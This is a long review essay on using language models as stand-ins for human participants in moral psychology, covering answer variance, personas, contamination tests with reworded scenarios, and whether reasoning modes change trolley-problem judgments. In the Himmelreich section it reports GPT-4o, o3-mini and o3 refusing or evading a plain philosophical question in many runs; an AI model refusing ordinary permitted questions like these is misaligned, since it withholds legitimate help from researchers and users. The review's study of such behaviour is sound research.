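Li, who co-wrote the 156-experiment study, attributes the inflated effects to sampling one system repeatedly. According to Tsinghua University, human participants are distracted by other thoughts, whereas a model stays essentially the same however often a researcher calls it. This explains well why a model's answers vary less, but it doesn't explain why the average difference between conditions should be larger.

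One reason might be that models tend to give the most common answer, which can be far from the average. Barabadi and colleagues report people's ratings of how moral it is to hand an employee over to smugglers to save the other employees. Among those who read the story in English, the most common rating was 1 out of 7, but only 20% chose it and the average was about 3.9. A respondent who always gave the most common answer would condemn the act much more strongly than the average participant.

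A model that always gives the most common answer can also miss an effect found in people. Most people who compared Kneer and Machery's lucky and unlucky mothers blamed them equally, so such a model would show no outcome effect.

Another proposal is that models answer as an expert would. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) describes a test in which simulated participants estimated the answers to general-knowledge questions, on which real people's guesses vary widely. Larger models were no better than smaller ones at imitating a crowd, and if anything were worse, because some gave answers too accurate to be human. The "correct answer" effect looks similar. But an expert would presumably avoid the error in the gift study, which GPT-3.5 made almost every time, so that result fits better with the idea that models give a typical answer.

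Fine-tuning probably contributes as well, since base models gave more varied survey answers and showed a much smaller side-effect effect than their fine-tuned versions. But fine-tuning may also make a model's answers more sensible, so base models aren't necessarily a better choice. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which tested 11 models on nine experiments in operations management, credits instruction tuning with helping models reproduce human findings.

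Li attributes the virtuous answers to the safeguards that companies build into their models. The models chose ethically safe answers even when the team told them to ignore social norms. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a comparison with base models.

### Personas, temperature and asking for the distribution

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more varied answers, but the added variation comes from noise rather than different values. This would be true even if a researcher chose a temperature at which the standard deviation matched people's. At a high enough temperature, a model would choose each rating on a scale from −4 to 4 about 11% of the time, even for murder.

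Personas are meant to make answers differ for a reason. Wong and Maier gave models personas that included personality traits as well as demographic details in a pilot rerun of Many Labs 2 (*Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*). The average variance became 2.4 times as large, and the share of studies that agreed with the human results rose from 7.7% to 37.5%. But the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it became only about 1.5 times as large. A standard deviation of 0.3 would become 0.46, still a third of the human value of 1.4.

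Demographic details alone seem to change models' answers little. In Park and colleagues' follow-up, the model kept giving the same "correct answer" when these details changed. Wu and Dreher gave their personas ages, genders and student status, and an age difference of almost 16 years changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points. Dillion and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B imitate 16,000 respondents to an international survey on family values. The correlation between its answers and those of the individual respondents was only 0.28.

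Dillion and colleagues generally came closer to the human distribution of moral ratings by asking a model to estimate the distribution in a single request than by having it rate each scenario 500 times. They tried several versions of the single request. In one, the model estimated what share of people would choose each rating. In another, it estimated the mean and standard deviation, which the researchers turned into a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. They also averaged the two resulting distributions. The best method depended on the model. GPT-5 did well at estimating shares, while GPT-3.5 did poorly at this and better with means and standard deviations. Qwen3-32B gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

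In the moral scenarios, the model gave its own rating in the repeated requests but answered about people in the other methods, so the comparison changed both the method and the question. The family-values survey is a fairer test because the model was told in each repeated request to answer as one randomly selected participant. The repeated requests still produced the worst match, personas did somewhat better, and direct estimates did best.

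Even the direct estimates only partly capture how much people disagree. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated with the real values at 0.53, and those of the older GPT models at 0.32 and 0.35. A bell curve also can't represent a public split into two camps. A larger problem is that a model estimating how people would answer is predicting their judgments, not making its own. Its predictions could show the right outcome effect even if its own judgments showed none, and they don't include the individual answers needed to study how one judgment relates to another.

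Training on human answers is a more ambitious remedy. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on 3,960 human decisions about kidney allocation. Qwen3-14B's accuracy in predicting people's choices between two patients rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. The fine-tuned models also began to choose a coin flip, as people sometimes did when undecided, but more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

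*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) applies this approach on a larger scale. Its training data includes 63 studies from the collection that Cui and colleagues released, with virtual respondents in place of the original participants. Those studies are therefore no longer an independent test of the model.

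## Testing for memorized studies with altered and new scenarios

The training data of language models probably includes many of the studies that researchers rerun on them. A model that matches people's answers on Knobe's chairman or the footbridge case may therefore be repeating what it learned about those stories. Researchers can check for this contamination in several ways, but no single check can rule out every kind.

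### What can leak into the training data

A model's training data may contain a study's vignette, its human results, or commentary that names the effect. Each would distort the results in a different way if the study were rerun on the model.

If a model had memorized only the vignette and not how people responded to it, there would be no particular reason to expect the human answer. But the model might respond to an altered version as if the story had not changed, because the altered version is so similar to the original.

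A model that had learned a study's result could copy it, perhaps only loosely. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro never varied their answers to either version of Knobe's question about intention, whereas his participants disagreed with one another. The models were therefore not reproducing the published percentages, but they may still have learned which answer was more common.

Published commentary on a study can push a model's answers toward the human result or away from it. A textbook account of the side-effect effect describes what most people answer, and a model may repeat that answer. A good deal of the writing on outcome effects, however, describes them as a bias. A model that connects the flood story with that writing might blame the two farmers equally because equal blame is easier to defend. Contamination would then hide an effect that the model shows in unfamiliar stories.

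### Asking a model what it has learned

The simplest test is to give a model the first half of a vignette and ask for the rest, or to ask which experiment the vignette comes from. If the model reproduces unusual wording exactly, the text was almost certainly in its training data. If it names the experiment, it has probably also learned some commentary on it. Neither result proves that this knowledge affects the model's moral judgments. Failure is even less informative, because a model may know the gist of a story without being able to recite it.

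Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, ran tests like these on 21 models and four questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They gave each model a questionnaire's name and an item's number and asked for the item. On average, the attempts were no closer in meaning to the real items than a short definition of the trait being measured, though GPT-5 did considerably better. When the researchers hid the most informative word in an item, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 79% of the time. The signs of contamination were weaker for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire than for the questionnaires on personality and values.

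The models also matched questionnaire items almost perfectly to the traits those items measure. Han and colleagues count this as memorization, but someone who had never seen the questionnaire could probably guess that a question about disgusting acts concerns purity. In another test, the researchers told models to answer in a way that would produce a particular score. GPT-5 missed by 0.10 points per item on average, compared with about 1.7 to 2.2 points for random answers. It could therefore fake a moral profile on request, but the test doesn't show whether it does so unprompted.

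A similar test checks whether a model can recall a study's published result. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave a model a paper's reference and main claim, but no data, and asked for the effect size. It flagged the study as potentially contaminated if the answer was within 0.05 of the published Cohen's d. Some flags will come from lucky guesses, since a model that always answered 0.30 would be flagged on every effect between 0.25 and 0.35. A model that gets the effect size wrong may still know the effect's direction, which is enough to reproduce it in the weakest sense.

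Searching the web for test material is an unreliable substitute for testing the model itself for memorization. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and found contamination in 13.8% of cases by web search and 72.5% by probing models' behavior. The paper also distinguishes verbatim memorization, which a paraphrase can defeat, from knowledge spread across many texts, which only new questions can avoid. Models' knowledge of famous moral vignettes is surely of the second kind. Philosophers have retold the trolley problem so often that another paraphrase is unlikely to disguise it.

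### Naming the experiment

Another approach is to tell the model which experiment it is in and see whether its answers change. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) did this with classic experiments from outside moral psychology. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people working with the experimenter all give the same wrong answer to an easy question about line lengths, and participants go along with them about 37% of the time. Bose wrote the other people's wrong answers into a transcript and asked the model for its own answer. Some prompts called the task a replication of Asch's experiment, while others presented it as a routine group task. Bose also wrote a version that replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols.

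OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B conformed 83.3% of the time with lines and 39.2% of the time with symbols when the prompt named the experiment, but never when it didn't. When the model conformed, it first gave the correct length and then switched to the group's answer. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

A difference like gpt-oss-120B's shows that the name affects the answers, but the reason is less clear. The model may have given the result it had learned, or it may have responded to the word "conformity" as an instruction. Bose suggests giving the task a false label to see whether the model behaves as the label implies, but has not yet done so. The line task is one of the best-known experiments in psychology, and gpt-oss-120B had evidently learned about it, but the model did not give the famous result until the prompt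 mentioned the experiment.

That is mildly reassuring for reruns of moral experiments, because most don't name the effect, though some come close. Pfeffer and colleagues named the trolley problem without describing it, and Almeida and colleagues told their models that they were reacting to vignettes on psychological scales.

### Studies published after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorized a result first made public after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Researchers can give one study to models with earlier and later cutoffs, or give one model studies from before and after its cutoff.

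*Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* compares models with different cutoffs on the same prompts. It uses Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose cutoffs run from August 2023 to July 2025, and two Llama models. If later models do no better in such a test, memorization probably isn't the reason for their accuracy. If they do better, the improvement could come from memorization or from newer models being generally more capable.

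Comparing studies avoids that problem because the model stays the same, although the newer studies may be easier or harder to predict. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026, *Nature*) used this design with 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated people's answers in each condition, and the researchers calculated the predicted effects from the differences between conditions. Many of the experiments appeared after GPT-4's training cutoff.

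GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, and the correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by the model's training cutoff. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues that used a slightly different set of effects, reports correlations of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for the unpublished experiments. If GPT-4's accuracy had come from memorized results, the correlation should have dropped for the unpublished experiments.

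This is the best evidence so far that a model can predict the results of experiments it has never encountered. Pooled human forecasts were about as accurate, which suggests that general knowledge of how Americans respond is enough to make these predictions. GPT-4 was worse at predicting the size of the effects. Its estimates were about twice as large as the real effects, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who was not an author of the study. In a second archive, of 15 very large experiments with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

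The result bears less directly on moral judgment because GPT-4 was predicting Americans' answers, not giving its own. The archive also covers social science experiments in general, so the overall correlation doesn't measure how well GPT-4 would predict the difference between two nearly identical moral vignettes. And an unpublished experiment may test an effect that textbooks have described for decades, so GPT-4 could still have memorized similar results even though the cutoff rules out memory of that experiment's own result.

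### Thirty scenarios with changed meanings

Researchers can also change what a familiar scenario means while keeping nearly all of its words. A model that relies on its memory of the original should miss the change. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues did this with 30 of the 464 scenarios on which GPT-3.5's judgments had correlated with people's at 0.95.

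They recruited 400 Americans, of whom 374 passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original scenarios or the reworded ones from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The instructions warned that some behaviors might seem bizarre and that surprising words were not errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur received the same instructions, along with some example scenarios and ratings, and answered ten times. These are some of the average ratings before and after the change:

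| Original | Reworded | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an elevator door on an elderly neighbor | An elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its owner | Looking for its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
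| Setting traps to kill stray cats | To kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair cross a busy intersection | Helping him into one | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

Across all 30 scenarios, the results were:

| | Correlation with people: original | Correlation with people: reworded | Correlation between own original and reworded ratings | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
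| People | | | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

The models' correlations with people fell partly because people's average ratings of the reworded scenarios were closer together. Errors of a given size reduce a correlation more when the ratings cover a narrower range. But the models' errors also grew. GPT-4o mini's ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.9 points for the original scenarios and 2.8 points for the reworded ones.

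The models also differed from one another. GPT-4o mini gave nearly identical ratings to original and reworded items, but Llama and Centaur changed their ratings by more than half as much as people did. A later paper, *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), summarizes the finding as nearly identical ratings, which describes GPT-4o mini better than the other two. For Llama and Centaur, the correlations between original and reworded ratings did not differ significantly from people's once Schröder and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, but with only 30 scenarios this test could easily miss a real difference. A second test found a significant difference between people and each of these two models. Separate lines relating reworded ratings to original ones fitted the combined data better than a single line.

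Centaur's result most weakens the case for a general simulator of human participants. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments and presented it as able to predict behavior in any experiment that can be described in words. On the reworded scenarios, its answers were no closer to people's than Llama's were. This kind of fine-tuning can generalize in other settings, though. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. For studies absent from training, their best model's predictions were 36% closer to the distributions of human answers than the original model's were.

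### Do models generalize over wording or over meaning?

Schröder and colleagues explain their results by arguing that any trained system is reliable only on new data that resembles its training data. Because a language model receives its input as a sequence of tokens, they expect it to respond similarly to similar sequences, even if the sequences mean different things. The model would then seem human on familiar scenarios but fail on novel experiments, where researchers most need its predictions.

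The argument that language models can't generalize over meaning because they learn from sequences of tokens is too broad. All four models learn this way, yet Llama changed its ratings almost three times as much as GPT-4o mini, and even GPT-4o mini raised its rating by 2.4 points when the traps were for rats. A model can also learn from text that a small difference matters. News stories about wrongfully convicted prisoners continue very differently from stories about rightfully convicted ones, so a model that distinguishes them will predict the text better. The data show that these models often failed to account for a change in meaning, but not that language models can't generalize over meaning.

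The strangeness of the new scenarios may explain some of the neglect. In one, someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, a man stops his wife from leaving earth. A model might treat such a sentence as a garbled version of the ordinary one, despite the warning that the odd words were intended. People also had trouble with the reworded scenarios, and the standard deviation of their ratings rose from an average of about 1.6 for the originals to 2.2. They also gave a positive rating to helping a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection, presumably because many read it as helping him across.

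However, the strangeness of a scenario can't explain the gap between the model's and people's ratings in the prisoner scenario. A campaign to free rightfully convicted people is easy to understand, but GPT-4o mini rated it more than five points higher than people did.

It is harder to tell whether memorization caused the mistakes. A careless reader who had never seen the originals could make them too, since the words "helped", "rescued" and "lashed" suggest a verdict by themselves. Researchers could test this with new pairs of scenarios that differ by one word. If a model misses those changes too, the cause is probably inattention to detail rather than memory of a particular study.

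The reverse alteration, which changes the wording but not the moral content, would be a useful control. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) sets out such a test for eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers make morally irrelevant changes to vignettes and measure how similar a model's responses are before and after, on a scale from −1 to 1. Responses to unrelated cases score 0.61 on average, so a score of 0.7 would be only slightly higher than that baseline. A model that ignored every change would get a perfect score on this test but fail Schröder and colleagues' test, so researchers need both to tell whether a model responds to the morally relevant details.

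None of the four models in the rewording experiment is current, and none of them reasons at length before it answers. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer models. The closest evidence is GPT-5's high correlation with people in Dillion and colleagues' study, where half of the scenarios were newly written. GPT-5 evidently handles new scenarios, but that study did not test whether its answers follow the wording or the meaning of a familiar one. A rerun would be easy because Schröder and colleagues published all 30 pairs with the human ratings, but newer models may have been trained on those pairs.

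### New scenarios and knowledge of the general effect

Writing new scenarios is the most direct way to prevent a model from recognizing a vignette. For example, models still distinguished means from side effects in the stories generated for Fränken and colleagues' study. Such a result rules out memory of a particular story and its published ratings as the explanation. This safeguard is weaker when a language model writes the scenarios, as GPT-4 did in that study, because it may reuse stories from its training data.

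If a model shows an effect in the published vignette but not in the new ones, it may have memorized the published study, or the new vignettes may be too weak to produce the effect in anyone. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to give the new vignettes to people as well. If people show the effect and the model doesn't, the model's success on the published vignette probably depended on familiarity with it.

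New content can also create an effect. In anchoring experiments, people's estimates shift toward a number the experimenter has mentioned. Bose found no anchoring when gpt-oss-120B estimated familiar quantities, but nearly complete anchoring when the quantities concerned invented commodities. Following the number may have been reasonable, since the model had no other information about these commodities. A moral vignette about an invented technology could cause a similar problem if the model treats a bad outcome as its only evidence of the technology's risk.

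Even a perfect set of new scenarios would not remove the model's general knowledge. A model that has learned that people call harmful side effects intentional can apply this to an unpublished story about a dam. Knowledge that suppresses an effect can also carry over to new scenarios. Bose found that gpt-oss-120B did not show the sunk cost effect, the error of favoring a project because money has already been spent on it, even when the project was invented. The model may lack the tendency, or it may have learned the standard advice to ignore sunk costs, which applies equally to an invented project.

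Effects that psychologists discovered only after a model's training cutoff would make a better test than new examples of old effects. Researchers could also use generalizations about people that the literature gets wrong, such as philosophers' assumption that people blame an unlucky driver more than a lucky one. Most people would not blame the unlucky driver more when comparing the two, but a model that had learned the assumption would.

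A more direct but very expensive test would be to train a model without the psychological and philosophical literature. If the model still showed an effect, that literature could not be the cause. The model could have learned the effect from ordinary writing, for example from people who blame unlucky drivers without having heard of moral luck.

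## Experiments that switch deliberation on and off

Researchers can also leave a scenario unchanged and vary how much a participant deliberates before judging it. Most of these experiments test the dual-process account of moral judgment, which Joshua Greene proposed to explain why people will flip the switch but not push the man. In this account, quick, effortless emotional responses tend to produce deontological judgments, which are easiest to justify by rights and duties. Slower, conscious reasoning about harms and benefits tends to produce utilitarian ones. The thought of pushing a man off a bridge triggers a strong emotional response that reasoning rarely overrides, while the thought of flipping a switch triggers little or none.

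The account began with brain scans. Dale and Gawronski (2022) describe early findings that people who made deontological judgments showed more activity in regions researchers linked to emotion. Scans can't show what causes a judgment, so psychologists turned to experiments that interfere with reasoning.

### Time pressure and cognitive load in people

If utilitarian judgments depend on slow reasoning, a distraction should make them slower or rarer. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the account, describes a well-known test by Greene and colleagues. A dilemma appeared on a screen one character at a time while digits scrolled past below it. In one condition, participants also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. This extra task, a form of cognitive load, slowed their utilitarian judgments. Other studies made participants memorize patterns of dots and found that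 they then made fewer utilitarian choices, according to *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*

These effects have been hard to replicate. Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, list several failed replications and suggest that the methods may not change how much people reflect. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports an experiment with about 1,100 people. Those under time pressure gave utilitarian answers to 48.6% of the dilemmas, compared with 45.3% for those who had to wait before answering. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what Greene's account predicts.

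The best summary of this evidence is Rehren's (2024) meta-analysis of 68 studies with 14,003 participants, *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*. On average, encouraging deliberation made judgments more utilitarian by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not quite statistically significant. Correcting for studies that probably went unpublished because of their results lowered the estimate to −0.02. The effect was also close to zero (0.05) for dilemmas like the footbridge case, where Greene expects the clearest effect. In studies where researchers had checked that the manipulation worked, the effect was 0.11 and statistically significant, but that figure is not corrected for unpublished studies.

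Correlational evidence has held up better. People with a more reflective thinking style tend to give more utilitarian answers. But Gouiran and Cova point out that this is true when people are asked whether a sacrifice is permissible, not when they are asked whether it is the best thing to do. They found that reflective people were also more lenient about minor wrongs that save nobody. Reflection may therefore be associated with tolerance rather than with a belief in saving as many lives as possible. Studies of language models have asked both whether a sacrifice is permissible and whether it is best, and the two questions are easy to confuse.

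### Thinking about reasons

In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) varied what people thought about, which a time limit does not control. They ran three experiments with a total of 917 people. Some participants had to think of reasons that would justify each answer, and others had to trust their gut reactions. The last experiment added a third group, who had to take a moment to think about their gut reactions.

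Everyone judged 48 dilemmas, which were 12 stories in four versions each. In each version, a moral norm either forbade or required the action, and the benefits of acting were either greater or smaller than the harms. The four versions let the researchers use a statistical method called the CNI model to separate sensitivity to norms, sensitivity to consequences, and a general preference for inaction.

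Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms in all three experiments, with effects of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.36 compared with gut reactions. It had no consistent effect on sensitivity to consequences. The increased sensitivity to norms remained when the groups had spent about equally long on the task, so extra time does not explain it. Thinking about gut reactions did not have the same effect. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that respect for norms comes mainly from fast emotion.

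One weakness is that the people who thought about reasons were the only ones who expected to explain their answers at the end. They may have chosen answers that would be easy to defend, and "killing is wrong" is an especially easy claim to defend. The findings also depend on the choice of measure. The usual measure, how often people approve of a forbidden act that does more good than harm, did not differ significantly between the groups in any of the three experiments.

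### What a dual-process pattern would look like in a model

A researcher can make a language model answer at once or let it write a chain of thought first, but can't hurry it with a deadline as one would a person. The chain of thought gives the model more computation, as extra time might give a person more thought, but it also adds content that the model can use in its answer. In that respect, it is more like Ng and colleagues' instruction than a time limit.

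If Greene's account applied to a model, reasoning should raise its approval of pushing the man much more than its approval of flipping the switch, because only pushing is strongly prohibited. If models instead resembled Ng and colleagues' participants, reasoning should make their answers depend more on whether a norm forbids or requires the act. The experiment has to compare the same model with and without reasoning, and the pattern should hold when the wording changes.

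A general increase in approved sacrifices would not be enough to show that reasoning had changed a model's moral outlook. Approving a sacrifice usually means choosing to act and answering "yes", and reasoning can affect both tendencies without changing that outlook. Step-by-step reasoning reduced omission bias in Lee and colleagues' experiments, and it greatly weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to answer "no" in Huang's experiments. A good test would therefore include cases in which the utilitarian choice is to do nothing. Having the model write an equally long passage about something irrelevant would also help to check that the content of the reasoning makes the difference.

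### Five models with reasoning on and off

Madur comes closest to the first of these requirements, a comparison within one model. The study's five models judged each of its 100 scenarios three times with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and three times with light reasoning. That made 3,000 calls, of which 2,963 gave usable answers. Besides a verdict, the models had to name the ethical theory behind it, such as utilitarianism or deontology. The table gives the share of scenarios on which the majority answer changed when reasoning was on:

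| | Reasoning tokens per call | Verdict changed | Named theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Few verdicts changed, and some of the changes were probably noise. When Madur repeated a question without changing the mode, the verdict varied on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and the mode. Comparing two separate batches of instant answers would have shown how many majority verdicts change by chance.

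Madur does not sort the changed verdicts by direction, so we can't tell from them whether reasoning made the models more willing to sacrifice people. The moral theories the models named give only a weak hint. DeepSeek called its judgments utilitarian 48% of the time with reasoning and 43% without. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 named utilitarianism and deontology more often and other theories less often, while the other three models barely changed. None of these shifts was statistically significant.

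Reasoning also seemed to bring the models closer together. On the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. But Madur selected these scenarios based on the models' instant answers, and disagreement that is partly due to chance tends to shrink when models answer again. The same selection meant that agreement could not rise on the 79 scenarios with unanimous instant answers, and it fell on four of them.

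The experiment may also have added too little deliberation to change much. Claude's deliberation averaged 33 tokens, which is a sentence or two. The instant answers also included some reasoning, since the prompt asked every model for a verdict followed by two or three supporting sentences. For some models, the modes may have differed mainly in whether a few sentences came before or after the verdict.

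### Are reasoning models more utilitarian?

With Greene's account in mind, Pfeffer and colleagues found that the reasoning model o1-mini approved of both sacrifices far more often than GPT-4o did. They asked whether models that are better at logic might be more open to utilitarian arithmetic because rights are harder to express as numbers.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment in March 2026 with the same version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, took its place, and Himmelreich added GPT-4o mini, which does not reason before answering. The overall pattern for the switch case was similar. Himmelreich then varied the prompt, with 100 runs per version. One version described the dilemma instead of only naming it. Another named it but asked whether the act was morally permissible instead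 of "Should I" do it. The table gives the share of "yes" answers:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, original prompt | 14% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Switch, described | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Switch, "permissible" | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Footbridge, original prompt | 0% | 7% | 2% | 5% |
| Footbridge, described | 0% | 0% | 71% | 43% |
| Footbridge, "permissible" | 0% | 92% | 53% | 9% |

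In the switch case, the gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models disappears with either new prompt. Himmelreich concludes that GPT-4o's low approval came from refusals triggered by the request for advice, not from a moral objection. Refusals and evasions did make up 69% of its answers to the original prompt. But the request for advice can't be the whole explanation, because the described version also asks "Should I pull the lever?" and GPT-4o answered "yes" every time. Removing the refusals also wasn't enough to make GPT-4o utilitarian. When a further version named the problem and asked "Should you pull the lever?", it almost never evaded the question but answered "no" 59% of the time.

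Himmelreich also cites GPT-4o mini as a model that, without any reasoning, approves of flipping the switch. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4o mini still answered "yes" 91% of the time when Himmelreich changed the question so that "yes" meant leaving the switch alone.

The footbridge results come closer to what Greene's account predicts. When the prompt describes the dilemma, all four models approve of flipping the switch, but only the two reasoning models ever approve of pushing the man. This difference did not appear with the original prompt because o3-mini refused to answer 86% of the time and o3 55% of the time. Himmelreich accepts that this part of Pfeffer and colleagues' finding partly holds up.

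Even so, the result is fragile. o3 approved of the push in 43% of its answers to the described version but in only 9% when asked whether the push was permissible. Recommending an act more often than permitting it would be strange, though these prompts also differ in whether they describe the dilemma. GPT-4o mini did the opposite, calling the push permissible 92% of the time and almost never recommending it. The reflective people in the studies that Gouiran and Cova discuss responded in much the same way, but GPT-4o mini did so without reasoning first. The four models also differ in their training, so the comparison can't show that reasoning itself produced the difference.

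GPT-4o's approval of flipping the switch fell from 30% on March 5 to 14% on March 14, though the prompt and model version were the same. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or some other part of the system around the model. A researcher who collected instant answers one week and reasoned answers the next could mistake a change like this for an effect of deliberation.

### Reasons before and after the decision

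Whether a model gives its reasons before or after it decides can also matter. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 640 dilemmas based on the Moral Machine's driverless-car scenarios. The two groups at risk varied in size and in features such as age and social status. The model reasoned step by step before deciding in one condition and gave its reasons after deciding in the other.

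Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist, meaning that they appeal to outcomes, and eight were deontological. Samway and colleagues subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones. They also scored the decisions from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger).

| | Consequentialist minus deontological reasons | Score for saving the larger group |
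|---|---|---|
| Decision first | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Reasons first | 0.05 | 0.79 |

When the models reasoned first, they saved more people but relied less on consequentialist reasons. These results seem to conflict if deontology means refusing to count lives, but the way the researchers classified the reasons may explain them. They counted egalitarianism as deontological, but the belief that all lives have equal value is a good reason to save five criminals instead of one doctor. Models that cited it more often did save the larger group more often. They counted a person's future contribution as consequentialist, although it could favor the doctor. Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide first rely more on associations with features such as status, then justify the choice by its consequences.

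These results provide little evidence about Greene's account, even though the decisions moved in the direction it predicts. All the dilemmas are about where a car goes, which makes them more like the switch case than the footbridge case. None involves pushing someone, so there is no strong prohibition for reasoning to overcome.

Samway and colleagues also paired six reasoning models with similar ordinary models that had been told to think step by step. The reasoning models scored higher for saving the larger group in all six pairs and relied more on consequentialist reasons in five. Two of the pairs differed only in whether a Qwen 3 model's reasoning mode was on, and turning it on shifted the balance toward consequentialist reasons by 0.17 and 0.22. Deliberation doesn't seem to push these models in a single moral direction, since their stated reasons became less consequentialist when they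 reasoned before deciding rather than after, but more consequentialist when they used a mode trained for reasoning. This conclusion assumes that the reasons a model writes are the ones behind its decision, which is uncertain.

### Induced emotions

If emotion and reasoning compete, a stronger emotion should shift a model's judgments, and reasoning should limit the shift. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions in language models either by prompting them to simulate a feeling or by adding a vector representing the emotion to their internal activations, which leaves the prompt unchanged. Their main results come from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its reasoning switched on.

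Disgust made the model condemn moral violations more severely, whichever method the researchers used. Anger made it choose harsher punishments in legal cases. Studies of people have reported both effects, though psychologists dispute how reliable the disgust effect is. Across the wider set of tasks, the emotional effects were less stable in judgments of vignettes than in structured choices such as bets.

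The model's written reasoning differed between the two methods. When the emotion came from the prompt, the model reasoned in a neutral tone and treated the emotion as a premise, as if working out what a frightened person would do. The results were often extreme. For example, the model never chose to gamble when prompted with even mild fear. This looks more like following an instruction than being influenced by a feeling. When the emotion came from the vector, the reasoning took on an emotional tone, and the effects were smaller and more like those seen in people.

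The vector is therefore the better candidate for something like an emotional process. But Tak and colleagues found that reasoning can amplify the effects of induced emotion, because the model can use its chain of thought to rationalize them. In Greene's account, reasoning overrides an emotional response instead.

### Irrelevant stories and pictures

People's moral behavior can also shift with things irrelevant to the decision. In one experiment, shoppers were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls, and in another, people were less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for similar effects with 30 short stories and 30 pictures, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A story might describe a picnic or a foul smell. They placed each story before a moral choice, separated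 by the word "Later".

In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral option by more than 30 percentage points on average, compared with no story. Much of this drop probably came from having extra text in the prompt. Every kind of story, even a pleasant one, made this model's choices worse, and the largest average drop in any model compared with a neutral story was only a little over 10 points. The pictures changed the probabilities by less than 2 points, and the stories had little effect on GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study.

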